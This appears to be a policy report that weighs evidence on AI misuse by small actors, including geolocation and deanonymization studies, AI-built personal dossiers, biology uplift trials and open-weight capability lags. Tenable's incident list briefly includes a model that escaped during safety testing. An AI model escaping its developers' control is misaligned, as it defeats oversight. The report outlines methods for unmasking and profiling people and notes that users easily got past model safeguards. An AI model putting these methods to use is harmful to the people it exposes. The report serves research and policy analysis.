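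*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, predicts that extremists will adopt AI as it becomes part of everyday software, mainly for propaganda and recruitment, and that the result will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". This forecast is about terrorists' typical use of AI, and it could be right without making the single catastrophe the Belfer Center describes any less likely. A compute threshold is less likely to catch the typical use, because a group can translate propaganda with a model far below the frontier.

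The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is more worried about open models. *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026) warns that open-source AI is spreading among malicious non-state actors and that policy has not kept pace. A project announced in UNIDIR's *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025) set out to map how such actors could obtain AI and then evaluate whether existing arms control and non-proliferation arrangements could help. Those arrangements mostly work by restricting materials and equipment that are hard to make. Chips are hard to make, but anyone who has a copy of a model's published weights can make another for free.

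### Who finds the cases, and who tells

Anthropic's evidence covers only misuse of its own model, Claude, though it believes, plausibly, that its cases reflect what is happening with all frontier models. Anthropic also decides what to publish. Its report gives simulated examples of the extortionist's instructions and ransom notes, so outsiders can't check them against the originals.

Security companies have a commercial interest in the threats they report. Tenable counts seven "confirmed incidents" in its cluster, but one is a model that escaped during safety testing, with no attacker involved, and Tenable describes three others only as early-stage exploitation. Its article ends with products that customers can use against the threat. This doesn't make its facts wrong, but a company selling such products has little reason to play down how autonomous or novel an attack was.

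The missing cases probably matter more. Investigators learned about the Zhuhai operator and the Taiwan campaign from the attackers' own files, and about the Mexican group from leaked conversations. A more careful crew running its own copy of a model would have no account for a developer to notice. Tenable observes that traffic from AI agents closely resembles legitimate security testing, so the crew's victims would see a break-in but might never learn that AI had played a part. The lack of a confirmed attack with downloaded weights is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

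How much AI helped the attackers is uncertain even in the known cases. In Taiwan the agents relied on weak passwords and badly configured systems, which human intruders have exploited for decades. Tenable judges that the agents made a familiar kind of attack faster, so a person without AI might also have got in, given a few more weeks.

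## Experiments on identifying and locating people from public posts

Public posts and photographs often reveal where a person lives or who is behind an anonymous account, without any need to break into a network. Several small research teams have measured how much of this information a computer can recover. Unlike the investigators of the Taiwan and Zhuhai break-ins, they usually knew the right answers in advance and could count the failures.

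### Locating a photograph

*PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that four people at Stanford, mostly students, trained to play GeoGuessr, an online game in which players see a street view and guess where in the world it is. The team downloaded pictures of 100,000 places from the game and started from CLIP, an OpenAI model already trained on 400 million captioned images, so a large company had again paid for the expensive part of the training.

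The program divides the map into cells and picks the likeliest one. Ordinary training would treat every wrong cell as equally wrong, even one just across the river from the right answer. The Stanford team gave partial credit instead:

**credit for a cell = e^(−extra distance ÷ 75 km)**

The extra distance is how much farther the cell's centre is from the true location than the correct cell's centre is. A cell with an extra distance of 75 km gets a credit of 0.37, and one with 300 km gets 0.02. The program then compares the picture with training pictures from the five most likely cells to choose an exact point.

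On 5,000 new locations, half of the program's guesses fell within 44 km of the truth, compared with 148 km for a version without the team's improvements. The program also won all six games against one of the world's best players. But only 5.4% of its guesses were within a kilometre, so it could often find the right region but rarely the right street. The team still withheld the trained weights because of the risk of misuse.

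*GeoRC* (2026) found that general-purpose models able to answer questions about pictures now roughly match purpose-built systems without extra training, although champion GeoGuessr players are still better. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 such models on four sets of images. The models did poorly on generic street views but reached 61% accuracy on pictures like those people post on social media, which matter more for privacy. *GeoShield* (2025) cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model was accurate to street level in 60% of cases. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test on 50 private selfies, in which o3 did much better than non-experts. The two papers may be describing the same experiment.

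Non-experts are a weak comparison, because anyone can use a free image search. The investigative journalism group Bellingcat included one such tool, Google Lens, in 500 tests it ran in June 2025. Bellingcat's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports that ChatGPT's o4-mini-high did best in those tests, but Google Lens beat most of the models. The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025) adds that the few ChatGPT models that beat Lens did so by a small margin. In mid-2025, then, AI gave a careful amateur only slightly more help than a free tool.

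Newer results show that accuracy depends heavily on the picture. *GeoContext* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), a two-person project, tested five models on street photographs from 109 sites in 30 cities, avoiding the most famous landmarks. At the 44 easier sites, Gemini 3.6 Flash placed 91.5% of pictures within a kilometre. An open-weight Qwen model with only 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer, placed 64.3%. At the 65 harder sites, the scores fell to 47.2% and 7.9%. Zhang and Wang used these same scores to sort the sites into easier and harder, which exaggerates the contrast somewhat.

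Size alone made little difference within the Qwen family. When the user gave a true but rough hint, such as the name of a place a few kilometres away, the 8-billion-parameter version got 30.6% of pictures right and the 235-billion-parameter version got 32.6%. *Learning to Wander* (2026) also found that open-weight Qwen models came close to the best closed models at naming the city and country, though Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate overall. A small actor can therefore locate many ordinary city photographs without renting anything, but the large developers' models are still better at locating difficult ones.

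Graylark Technologies, a small company in Boston, sells this ability. Its tool, GeoSpy, was open to the public for months, and some users asked for help stalking particular women, according to 404 Media's *The Powerful AI Tool That Cops (or Stalkers) Can Use*. The founder pushed back against these requests, and the company closed public access after 404 Media contacted him. 404 Media's *Cops Are Buying ‘GeoSpy’, an AI That Geolocates Photos in Seconds* reported that the Los Angeles police and the Miami-Dade sheriff's office had bought access. Cox (2026), in *AI Company Lets Cops Pinpoint Specific Houses*, found that the tool, now called Raven, can match a photograph of a room to a specific home. It clearly draws on the property sites Zillow and Airbnb, so, like Clearview's face search, it relies partly on pictures that other people had already put online.

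### From forum posts to a name

Text can also reveal personal details. A commuter who complains about waiting for a "hook turn" probably lives in Melbourne, where drivers often have to make that manoeuvre. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) tested how well language models infer personal traits from such clues. The team, four researchers at ETH Zurich, collected 520 profiles from the discussion site Reddit and labelled them by hand with traits such as age, income and place of birth. GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time. The open-weight Llama 2 reached 66% with 70 billion parameters and 51% with 7 billion.

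These figures measure agreement with the researchers' labels, and the researchers had no way to confirm a stranger's income. They also left out labels they were unsure of, which removed some of the hardest cases. Still, the clues were evidently in the text. GPT-4 got the location right 86% of the time with the original text, and about 55% of the time after a commercial tool had deleted every place name it could find.

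In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) went beyond listing people's traits and used AI to identify them by name. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, and an AI agent then searched the web for each person. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for the rest.

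Two measures describe such a result. Precision is the share of the names given that are right, and recall is the share of all the people who could be found that the method finds:

**precision = 226 ÷ (226 + 25) = 90%**

**recall = 226 ÷ 338 = 67%**

An attacker can usually raise precision by answering only when confident, but will then find fewer people. In another experiment, the team started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. A model summarised what each user had revealed, and a search found the most similar accounts. Stronger models then compared the most likely candidates and gave a confidence score, and the system answered only when the score was high enough. At 99% precision, this method found 45.1% of the people. The best older technique, adapted from an attack that had identified people in anonymous Netflix film ratings,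 found 0.1%.

Recall fell slowly as the number of candidates grew. At 90% precision, it was 68.3% among 1,000 candidates and 55.2% among 89,000, and the team roughly projects 45% among a million. How much a person had written mattered more. When the researchers tried to match Reddit users across film forums, they found 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more of the same films in both places, but 3.1% of those with only one film in common.

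The newest frontier models can sometimes identify a writer without searching the web. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Iyyer (2026) gave models a single text, without web access or a list of suspects, and asked who wrote it. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the writers of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that a machine-learning conference had never made public. Accuracy depended on how much of a person's other writing the model had seen in training, so academics are unusually exposed. *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁* (一水, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash identified only 5.4% of the reviewers. As with difficult photographs, the best closed models are far ahead, and here a small actor without access to one would identify very few people.

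### From a name to a file

Once someone has a person's name, an AI agent can collect other public information about them. Fredrik Heiding and co-authors used an agent to research volunteers and write them phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a link. *An LLM Agent-based Framework for Whaling Countermeasures* (2026) summarises the results. Of the automated profiles, 88% were accurate and useful and 4% were inaccurate. Generic scam emails got 12% of recipients to click, compared with 54% for both emails written by human experts and fully automated ones.

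In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding's team explains that the automated emails drew on detailed personal profiles, whereas the experts' emails were only partly personalised. The tie therefore doesn't show that the model wrote as well as the experts, who might have done better with the same information. But preparing a detailed profile of every target by hand takes time, and the automation was meant to avoid that work.

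Researchers at ETH Zurich, Cedar Research and the evaluation group METR released *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* on December 1, 2026. In the study, an AI agent investigated about 140 volunteers, with their consent, and wrote a file on each that averaged 12,800 words and 12 photographs. 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026) reports that 89 of them read their whole file and rated its accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average. Four in five found at least one item that shocked them, and 27% thought the contents could seriously harm them or someone close to them. In one case, the agent worked out when two of a volunteer's relationships had begun and ended, which exposed an affair the volunteer had thought well hidden.

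### Following a phone with advertisements

Tracking a person doesn't require a language model. In 2017 Paul Vines, Franziska Roesner and Tadayoshi Kohno of the University of Washington showed that an ordinary advertiser could do it for roughly $1,000, according to a university announcement. Phones carry an advertising identifier, and a buyer can ask an advertising company to show an ad to one particular identifier. The company then reports where it served the ad, even if the phone's owner never clicks on it. A buyer who ties ads to particular places and apps can learn where the phone goes and which apps its owner uses, including dating apps.

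University of Washington's *Security Lab researchers uncover how online advertising can be used* (2017) reports that the team tested the tracking method on 10 real and 10 simulated users. The sample is too small to show how often the method would fail, and a buyer must first learn the target's identifier. Still, the test shows that a jealous spouse with a modest budget could buy surveillance most people associate with governments. No rule about model size would have affected this, because the tracking capability belonged to the advertising industry, which sold it to anyone with an account.

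### When labour was the protection

Most of the facts in these experiments were public before any model read them, and researchers have long known that a few harmless facts can identify someone. Lermen and colleagues cite a finding by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney that postcode, birth date and sex are enough to single out 87% of Americans. People were protected because joining the facts together took work. Lermen and colleagues call this "practical obscurity", the assumption that unmasking people is possible in theory but too expensive to do to many people. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) similarly describes the need for expertise and tedious labour as a practical barrier, which language models now lower.

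The prices support this argument.

| Experiment | Task | By hand | Automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staab and colleagues | Infer traits from 520 Reddit profiles | 112 hours of labelling | about half an hour, at the reported 240-fold speed-up |
| Lermen and colleagues | Name the person behind one account | possibly hours for an investigator | $1 to $4 |
| *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, reported by 爱范儿 | Match a professional investigator's findings | nearly $300 | $16 |

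Saving $284 changes little for someone obsessed with a single victim, but it matters more to someone with many targets. Investigating all 1,000 members of a support group would cost nearly $300,000 by hand and $16,000 with the agent. Hiring an investigator also means explaining the job to another person, who may refuse it, as GeoSpy's founder refused users who wanted to stalk women.

*Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) objects that the risk is "not unique to LLMs", since people can draw the same inferences more slowly. That is true but understates the change, because people who were protected only by the slowness of the work lose that protection when it becomes fast. The advertising study is a better objection to the labour argument. Advertising companies had already linked up data on people's movements by 2017, so that kind of data had lost its protection before language models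 arrived.

None of these teams needed a computing cluster. Lermen and colleagues spent less than $2,000 on their agent experiments. They rented models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for the larger matching tests. Those companies could in principle refuse such work, but the researchers doubt the companies could recognise it, because each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. A government that watches the largest developers would therefore know about the models but might miss this use of them.

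### False matches and easy test cases

The experiments probably overstate how many people an attacker could find. Somebody who links a forum account to a LinkedIn page isn't trying to hide, and may leave more clues than a careful whistleblower. Lermen and colleagues accept this, but argue that a cautious attacker should make no more false guesses in real life than in their tests.

How far anyone can trust a match also depends on how many of the accounts have a match to find. In the main tests, all of them did. The researchers estimate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, a version of their method would still find 9% of the matches at 90% precision. Among a million accounts, 100 would have a match and the method would find nine of them, so to reach 90% precision it could give only one wrong name among all the other accounts. The evidence that it could do this is weak, because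 the team had only about 5,000 accounts without a match to test it on. Even no errors on those 5,000 would be statistically compatible with a true error rate of 6 in 10,000, which would produce about 600 wrong names alongside the nine right ones.

Lermen and colleagues also tested their agent on interviews with scientists about their use of AI, which Anthropic had published after removing some details to conceal the scientists' identities. Of the 125 scientists, the agent investigated the 33 who had discussed their past research. It seemed to identify nine correctly and two incorrectly, and it refused or gave no answer for the other 22. The team had to judge the matches by hand, so these numbers are uncertain, but a recall of 27% is far below the 67% on Hacker News. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* is closer to real life because its subjects could check the results themselves. But people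 with dangerous secrets are less likely to volunteer, and about a third of the participants did not finish reading their files.

A method that works poorly on average can still be dangerous. Identifying nine scientists out of 33 would be a very good result for a government hunting critics, though a poor one for a census. As with face search, errors need not stop a stalker, and people running a harassment campaign may not care that one of their ten targets is the wrong person. False matches weaken the claim that anonymity is over for everyone, but they also create a second group of victims, the people wrongly identified.

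### Uses in journalism and human-rights work

Investigators who expose crimes use the same methods. Human-rights groups, for example, work out where someone filmed an alleged atrocity before they rely on the footage. Bellingcat's *Can AI Chatbots Be Used for Geolocation?* calls geolocation one of the main methods of open source research and notes that it can take a lot of time. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?*, a report mainly about the dangers, lists investigative journalism among the possible benefits. Willison (2025) quotes Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins, who compared using the new models to replacing a hand whisk with an electric one, "just the same job done quicker", and added that somebody still has to check the result.

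The models are weakest at verifying photographs. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* describes a test in which seven models answered 280 queries about news pictures. Only 14 answers gave the right place, date and photographer. None of the models Zhang and Wang tested could reliably tell whether a photograph came from within 150 metres of a named place. When a model wrongly confirmed a location, it was at least 80% confident in 83.8% of cases, so a reporter can't use the model's confidence to catch the mistakes.

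A reporter who publishes the wrong location may accuse the wrong army unit, so journalists have to spend time on verification that a stalker can skip. Journalists may also lose access to tools before stalkers do. When Graylark closed GeoSpy to the public, it shut out honest amateurs as well as the people asking for help with stalking, and kept selling the tool to the police.

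## Experiments on whether AI helps novices with biology and chemistry

Identifying a stranger from forum posts takes only information, so a computer can do it alone, but somebody has to make a biological or chemical weapon in a laboratory from real materials. Supporters of compute thresholds still cite these weapons more often than any other danger. They fear that a few people with a good model could do what once took an institution. Researchers test this by measuring uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the tools they already had.

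### Forty thousand molecules in six hours

The most famous result in this field is the MegaSyn experiment, which defenders of compute thresholds cite. It is older than ChatGPT and comes from a small drug-discovery company. The company's researchers, Urbina and co-authors (2022), had a model that proposed new molecules and marked them down if they were likely to be toxic. As a test, they reversed the toxicity scoring. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* reports that in under six hours the system proposed tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical-warfare agents and new structures that it predicted would be even more toxic. MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition puts the number at 40,000.

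A list like this is far from a weapon. Nobody made or tested any of the molecules, so the predictions could be wrong. A chemist would still have to work out how to make one, obtain the ingredients, survive the work, and produce enough of it in a form that could reach victims. Attackers have never been short of known poisons, so the list didn't remove their main obstacle. But Urbina and co-authors did show that the design step doesn't need scale, since a small company redirected a tool built for medicine in less than a working day.

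### Trials on paper and on screen

The first well-known trial of uplift in biology tested only planning. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had groups of three play attackers, some with a language model and some without. The plans made with a model did not differ significantly from those made without one, and RAND, which ran the trial, concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk". But only 15 groups took part, so the researchers could have detected only a large effect. Walsh (2024) warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists against treating the findings as conclusive.

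Models then improved quickly on written tests. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). This result covers only the model working alone, and a beginner might not know what to ask it.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Most of the team came from Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. Ten participants from non-scientific backgrounds alternated between using AI models and using only the internet. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one task each, either with or without AI.

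The AI users got just over 17% of answers right, compared with about 5% for people with only the internet. Zhang and colleagues describe this as being 4.16 times more accurate, but that number is an odds ratio. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

**odds without AI = 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.053**

**odds with AI = 4.16 × 0.053 = 0.219, or a probability of 0.219 ÷ 1.219 = 18%**

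The small difference from the reported 17% comes from rounding. The share of right answers therefore rose to about three and a half times the baseline, which is still a large effect. The 95% interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87, which corresponds to roughly 12% to 27% of answers right, given a 5% baseline.

AI-assisted novices also outscored experts on three of the four tests where the team had experts' scores. On a virology test, they scored 27.7%, against 22.2% for the experts and 5.1% for novices without AI. The comparison with experts favours the novices, because the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes a question. On most of the tests, the novices would have scored higher by submitting the best model's answers unchanged. In molecular biology, a model working alone scored 49.2%, almost double the assisted novices' 25.3%.

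On one long virology task, people with AI did no better than those with only the internet, scoring 53.4% against 58.2%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that finding it would have been the hardest part. If so, much of the help a chatbot gives beginners is in finding the right papers. The task is weak evidence for this, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

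The models' safeguards seem to have done little, since 89.6% of the AI users gave no sign of trouble getting past them. This is weaker evidence than if they had said directly that they had no trouble, and some participants had experience testing language models, but more users should have complained if the safeguards had worked well.

### Eight weeks in a real laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly split them into two groups. One group of 76 had the internet, and the other 77 also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on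 five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic code. They had safety training but no instructions on how to do the tasks. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 AI users (5.2%) and five of the 76 others (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. If two more AI users had finished, their group would have been ahead.

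The researchers planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of participants would finish without AI and 40.4% with it. Far fewer did, so they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The finding of "no significant difference" therefore does not rule out a moderate effect.

The AI group did better on most of the other measures. More of them learned to grow cells successfully, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After the trial, they pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with AI as without it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls this "a positive trend". I would put more weight on the upper end of the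 estimate's uncertainty interval, which suggests that these models are unlikely to multiply these users' success rate by more than 2.6.

| Trial | Measure | Without AI | With AI | Effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Right answers on computer tasks | about 5% | just over 17% | odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues | Completed all three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | ratio of rates 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
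| Hong and colleagues | Grew cells successfully | 55.3% | 68.8% | ratio of rates 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
| Hong and colleagues | Typical task, estimated after the trial | not applicable | not applicable | ratio of rates 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The five people who finished without AI did so within eight weeks and without a teacher. But they had the support of an institution, Active Site, which provided an equipped laboratory, materials and a wage.

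### Why the screen and the bench disagree

Both trials used models from the middle of 2025, so better technology can't explain the gap between their results. The gap arises partly because an expert has already noticed and described the problem in a test question. In a laboratory, a beginner has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it and judge whether the model's answer makes sense. Some laboratory work is also easier to show than to describe. Both groups in Hong's trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

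The models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study for SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the AI group's conversations and notebooks. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied stock and then assemble them by hand. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as choosing correctly, but many had requested both right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people started the lab work with materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

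This makes the hands-on work look easier, because the success rate rises from 21% (12 out of 56) to 41% (12 out of 29). If all 60 had received correct advice and succeeded at the higher rate, there would have been about 25 successes. That is surely too optimistic, since those who chose correctly were probably the more able participants. Still, the reanalysis fits the original results, in which DNA assembly was the only task that the AI group completed less often than the internet-only group.

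Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly worded questions better, so repeating the trial with current models would probably show more uplift. That result would not by itself show how much the risk outside a laboratory had changed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in such a trial with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. But experts and practised forecasters have a poor record on this subject, having wrongly predicted that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks.

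### The dispute over hands-on skill and materials

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people find hard to write down or teach. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that even state weapons programmes with money and trained scientists struggled, partly because this knowledge belongs to teams and is hard to transfer. On that view, a small group lacks tacit knowledge that no chatbot can provide.

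Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) object in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it, but diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience. They believe the simplest path to misuse needs only the basic skills, which a great many people have. American universities awarded an estimated 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022.

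Active Site's results give some support to each side. More than half of the internet-only group taught themselves to keep cells growing, a task the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Yet only nine of the 153 participants finished the three core tasks. The two sides disagree about whether a dangerous result takes only routine work or also the judgement to rescue a failed experiment, and nobody can ethically run the trial that would settle this.

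Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further than Jia and colleagues and conclude that models can already guide a motivated person in making a biological weapon. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and they judge that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on producing a dangerous virus. One of the three was the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which anyone can download, so if Brent and McKelvey are right, nobody can withdraw that help. But they assessed the models' instructions without having anyone follow them, and the novices in Hong's trial had newer models and mostly failed. One successful bomb-maker is also weak evidence of how often such attempts succeed.

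Active Site's trial left out buying supplies and setting up a laboratory, which an attacker would also have to do without arousing suspicion. These barriers don't depend on how much compute went into the attacker's chatbot. Some suppliers, such as companies that make DNA to order, can check what a customer wants and refuse to sell it.

The trials also didn't test groups with one trained biologist, who may be the small actors that matter most. The biologist would already have the hands-on skill and could recognise bad advice, so AI might help them more than it helps a beginner, and evidence about novices can't rule that out.

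Automation could eventually make the skill less important for everyone. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment and operate the instruments. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some of the equipment failures. A user of such a laboratory needs less skill but needs the owner's permission, at least until the equipment is cheap enough for a small group to buy.

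### Specialised biological models

Chatbots might allow more people to attempt an attack. The worry about specialised biological tools, which are models trained on data such as genetic sequences to do work like designing proteins, is different. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* suggests that some of them could advance science itself and so make deadlier attacks possible. As an example of progress in design, Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, describes researchers who used generative models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They then made the viruses, and some worked. Unlike the 40,000 molecules, the working designs passed a physical test, though it took professional scientists to carry it out.

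Specialised tools need far less compute than language models, so the 2023 executive order set their reporting threshold a thousand times lower. GovAI considers it an open question whether compute is a good guide to how dangerous they are. Zakaria of RAND Europe notes that developers can build many of these tools with modest compute and open data, so hardware controls may not reach them.

RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have surveyed AI biological tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) gives the total as 1,107 tools in 76 countries, and Zakaria's slides give 1,131. The researchers examined 57 of the most advanced in detail. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, they rated 13 "red", meaning high concern, and 15 "amber", meaning the tools should be reviewed case by case. About half needed no immediate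 action.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that eight of the 13 tools with high misuse potential (61.5%) were fully open source. This figure is partly circular, because the assessors counted accessibility towards the rating, so an open tool was more likely to be rated red. The survey also found no correlation between a tool's dangerous capabilities and how easily people could get it, which is better evidence of how developers behave. Developers of the more dangerous tools were evidently no more careful about releasing them. Another study in the same report found safeguards of any kind on only 3% of 375 tools.

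This is the strongest evidence from biology against the third claim about scale, that dangerous capabilities require very large resources. But the ratings are experts' judgements of what a tool could contribute, and users still have to do all the laboratory work after a tool predicts or designs something. They have also needed training to use the tools properly.

A language model might supply that training. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven models as agents. Many chose a suitable tool for a stated function about 80% of the time, but all did worse when the question described a realistic project. The models could also operate two tools, but most did so inconsistently, and more biological detail did not reliably help. The leading closed models often refused or ran into content filters, especially when a task involved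 viruses. Someone who wants to combine a small open tool with the best available assistant therefore still has to get past a large developer's safeguards or settle for an open-weight assistant.

### Withholding the dangerous data

A developer who plans to release a model openly can leave hazardous material out of its training data. Someone who removes the model's refusals can use anything it learned in training, but has to supply the material that was left out.

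O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on text with dual-use biology filtered out. The models did no worse on unrelated subjects, and fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text largely failed to restore the missing knowledge. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, fine-tuning on that much text takes about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or $15 to $70 in chip rental on Denain and Wu's assumptions. The experiment therefore shows resistance to a cheap attack, and a small actor could afford a much longer one if it could find enough text. More easily, it could supply the missing information with the question, for instance through a search tool, and the models could still use it, so filtering works best for information that is hard to find elsewhere.

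Biological tools learn from sequences instead of text, and many of these sequences are public. Black and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, took an open model whose developers had left the viruses most relevant to human disease out of its training data, and fine-tuned it on some of the missing data. This restored only a little of the missing ability. On one test of prediction, the model scored 0.6, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

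Withholding the whole tool may not work much better. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from an industry body of large AI developers that also helped to fund Active Site's trial, warns that agents may increasingly be able to imitate restricted tools using published papers and open software, and may also help people restore abilities that developers had filtered out. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test, built with SecureBio, of whether coding agents can re-create a biological tool from limited public information. If they can, keeping a tool private while publishing its method only delays others until someone uses an agent to rebuild it from the paper.

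## Measurements of how soon and how cheaply leading abilities reach small budgets

Keeping a biological tool or a frontier model private delays other people but does not stop them, so the length of the delay matters. For models, this lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed frontier model and its appearance in an open-weight model or on cheap hardware. A lag of many years would support the second claim about scale, that having a capability later still takes very large resources. Most recent estimates fall between two and ten months.

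### How to measure a lag

Researchers first score an open-weight model on a set of tests. They then look for the earliest closed model that scored at least as high:

**lag at release = date the open weights came out − date a closed model first reached that score**

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag using a general index of ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Moonshot published the model's weights on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level. By December 3, when Raschka wrote, no better open-weight model had come out, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

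Lags are easy to understand, but they fluctuate because the closed frontier moves only when somebody releases a new model. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored only 14 points more than Ergo, but its lag was 84 days shorter. Past releases show no steady trend. At release, the largest Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026.

### The lag in hacking

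The lag in a dangerous skill can be larger or smaller than the lag on a general index. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking separately and published its first estimate of that lag in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It found that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025.

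The lower end of that range comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program. Eighteen needed only a general technical background, and eight were at the level of someone with over ten years' experience in cybersecurity. Each model had five attempts at each task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as two closed models from February at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier.

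The upper end comes from a test on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier of hacking even at release.

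AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few such networks. A model may also stall in one either because it can't break into the next machine or because it can't keep a long plan going. The networks have no defenders, so the results are weak evidence about attacks on a well-protected company. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so their real lag may be slightly shorter than measured.

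In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen, and GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before those jumps. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, accordingly judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The two findings are compatible, because a model can be a few months behind and still be much weaker if the leading models improved sharply in those months.

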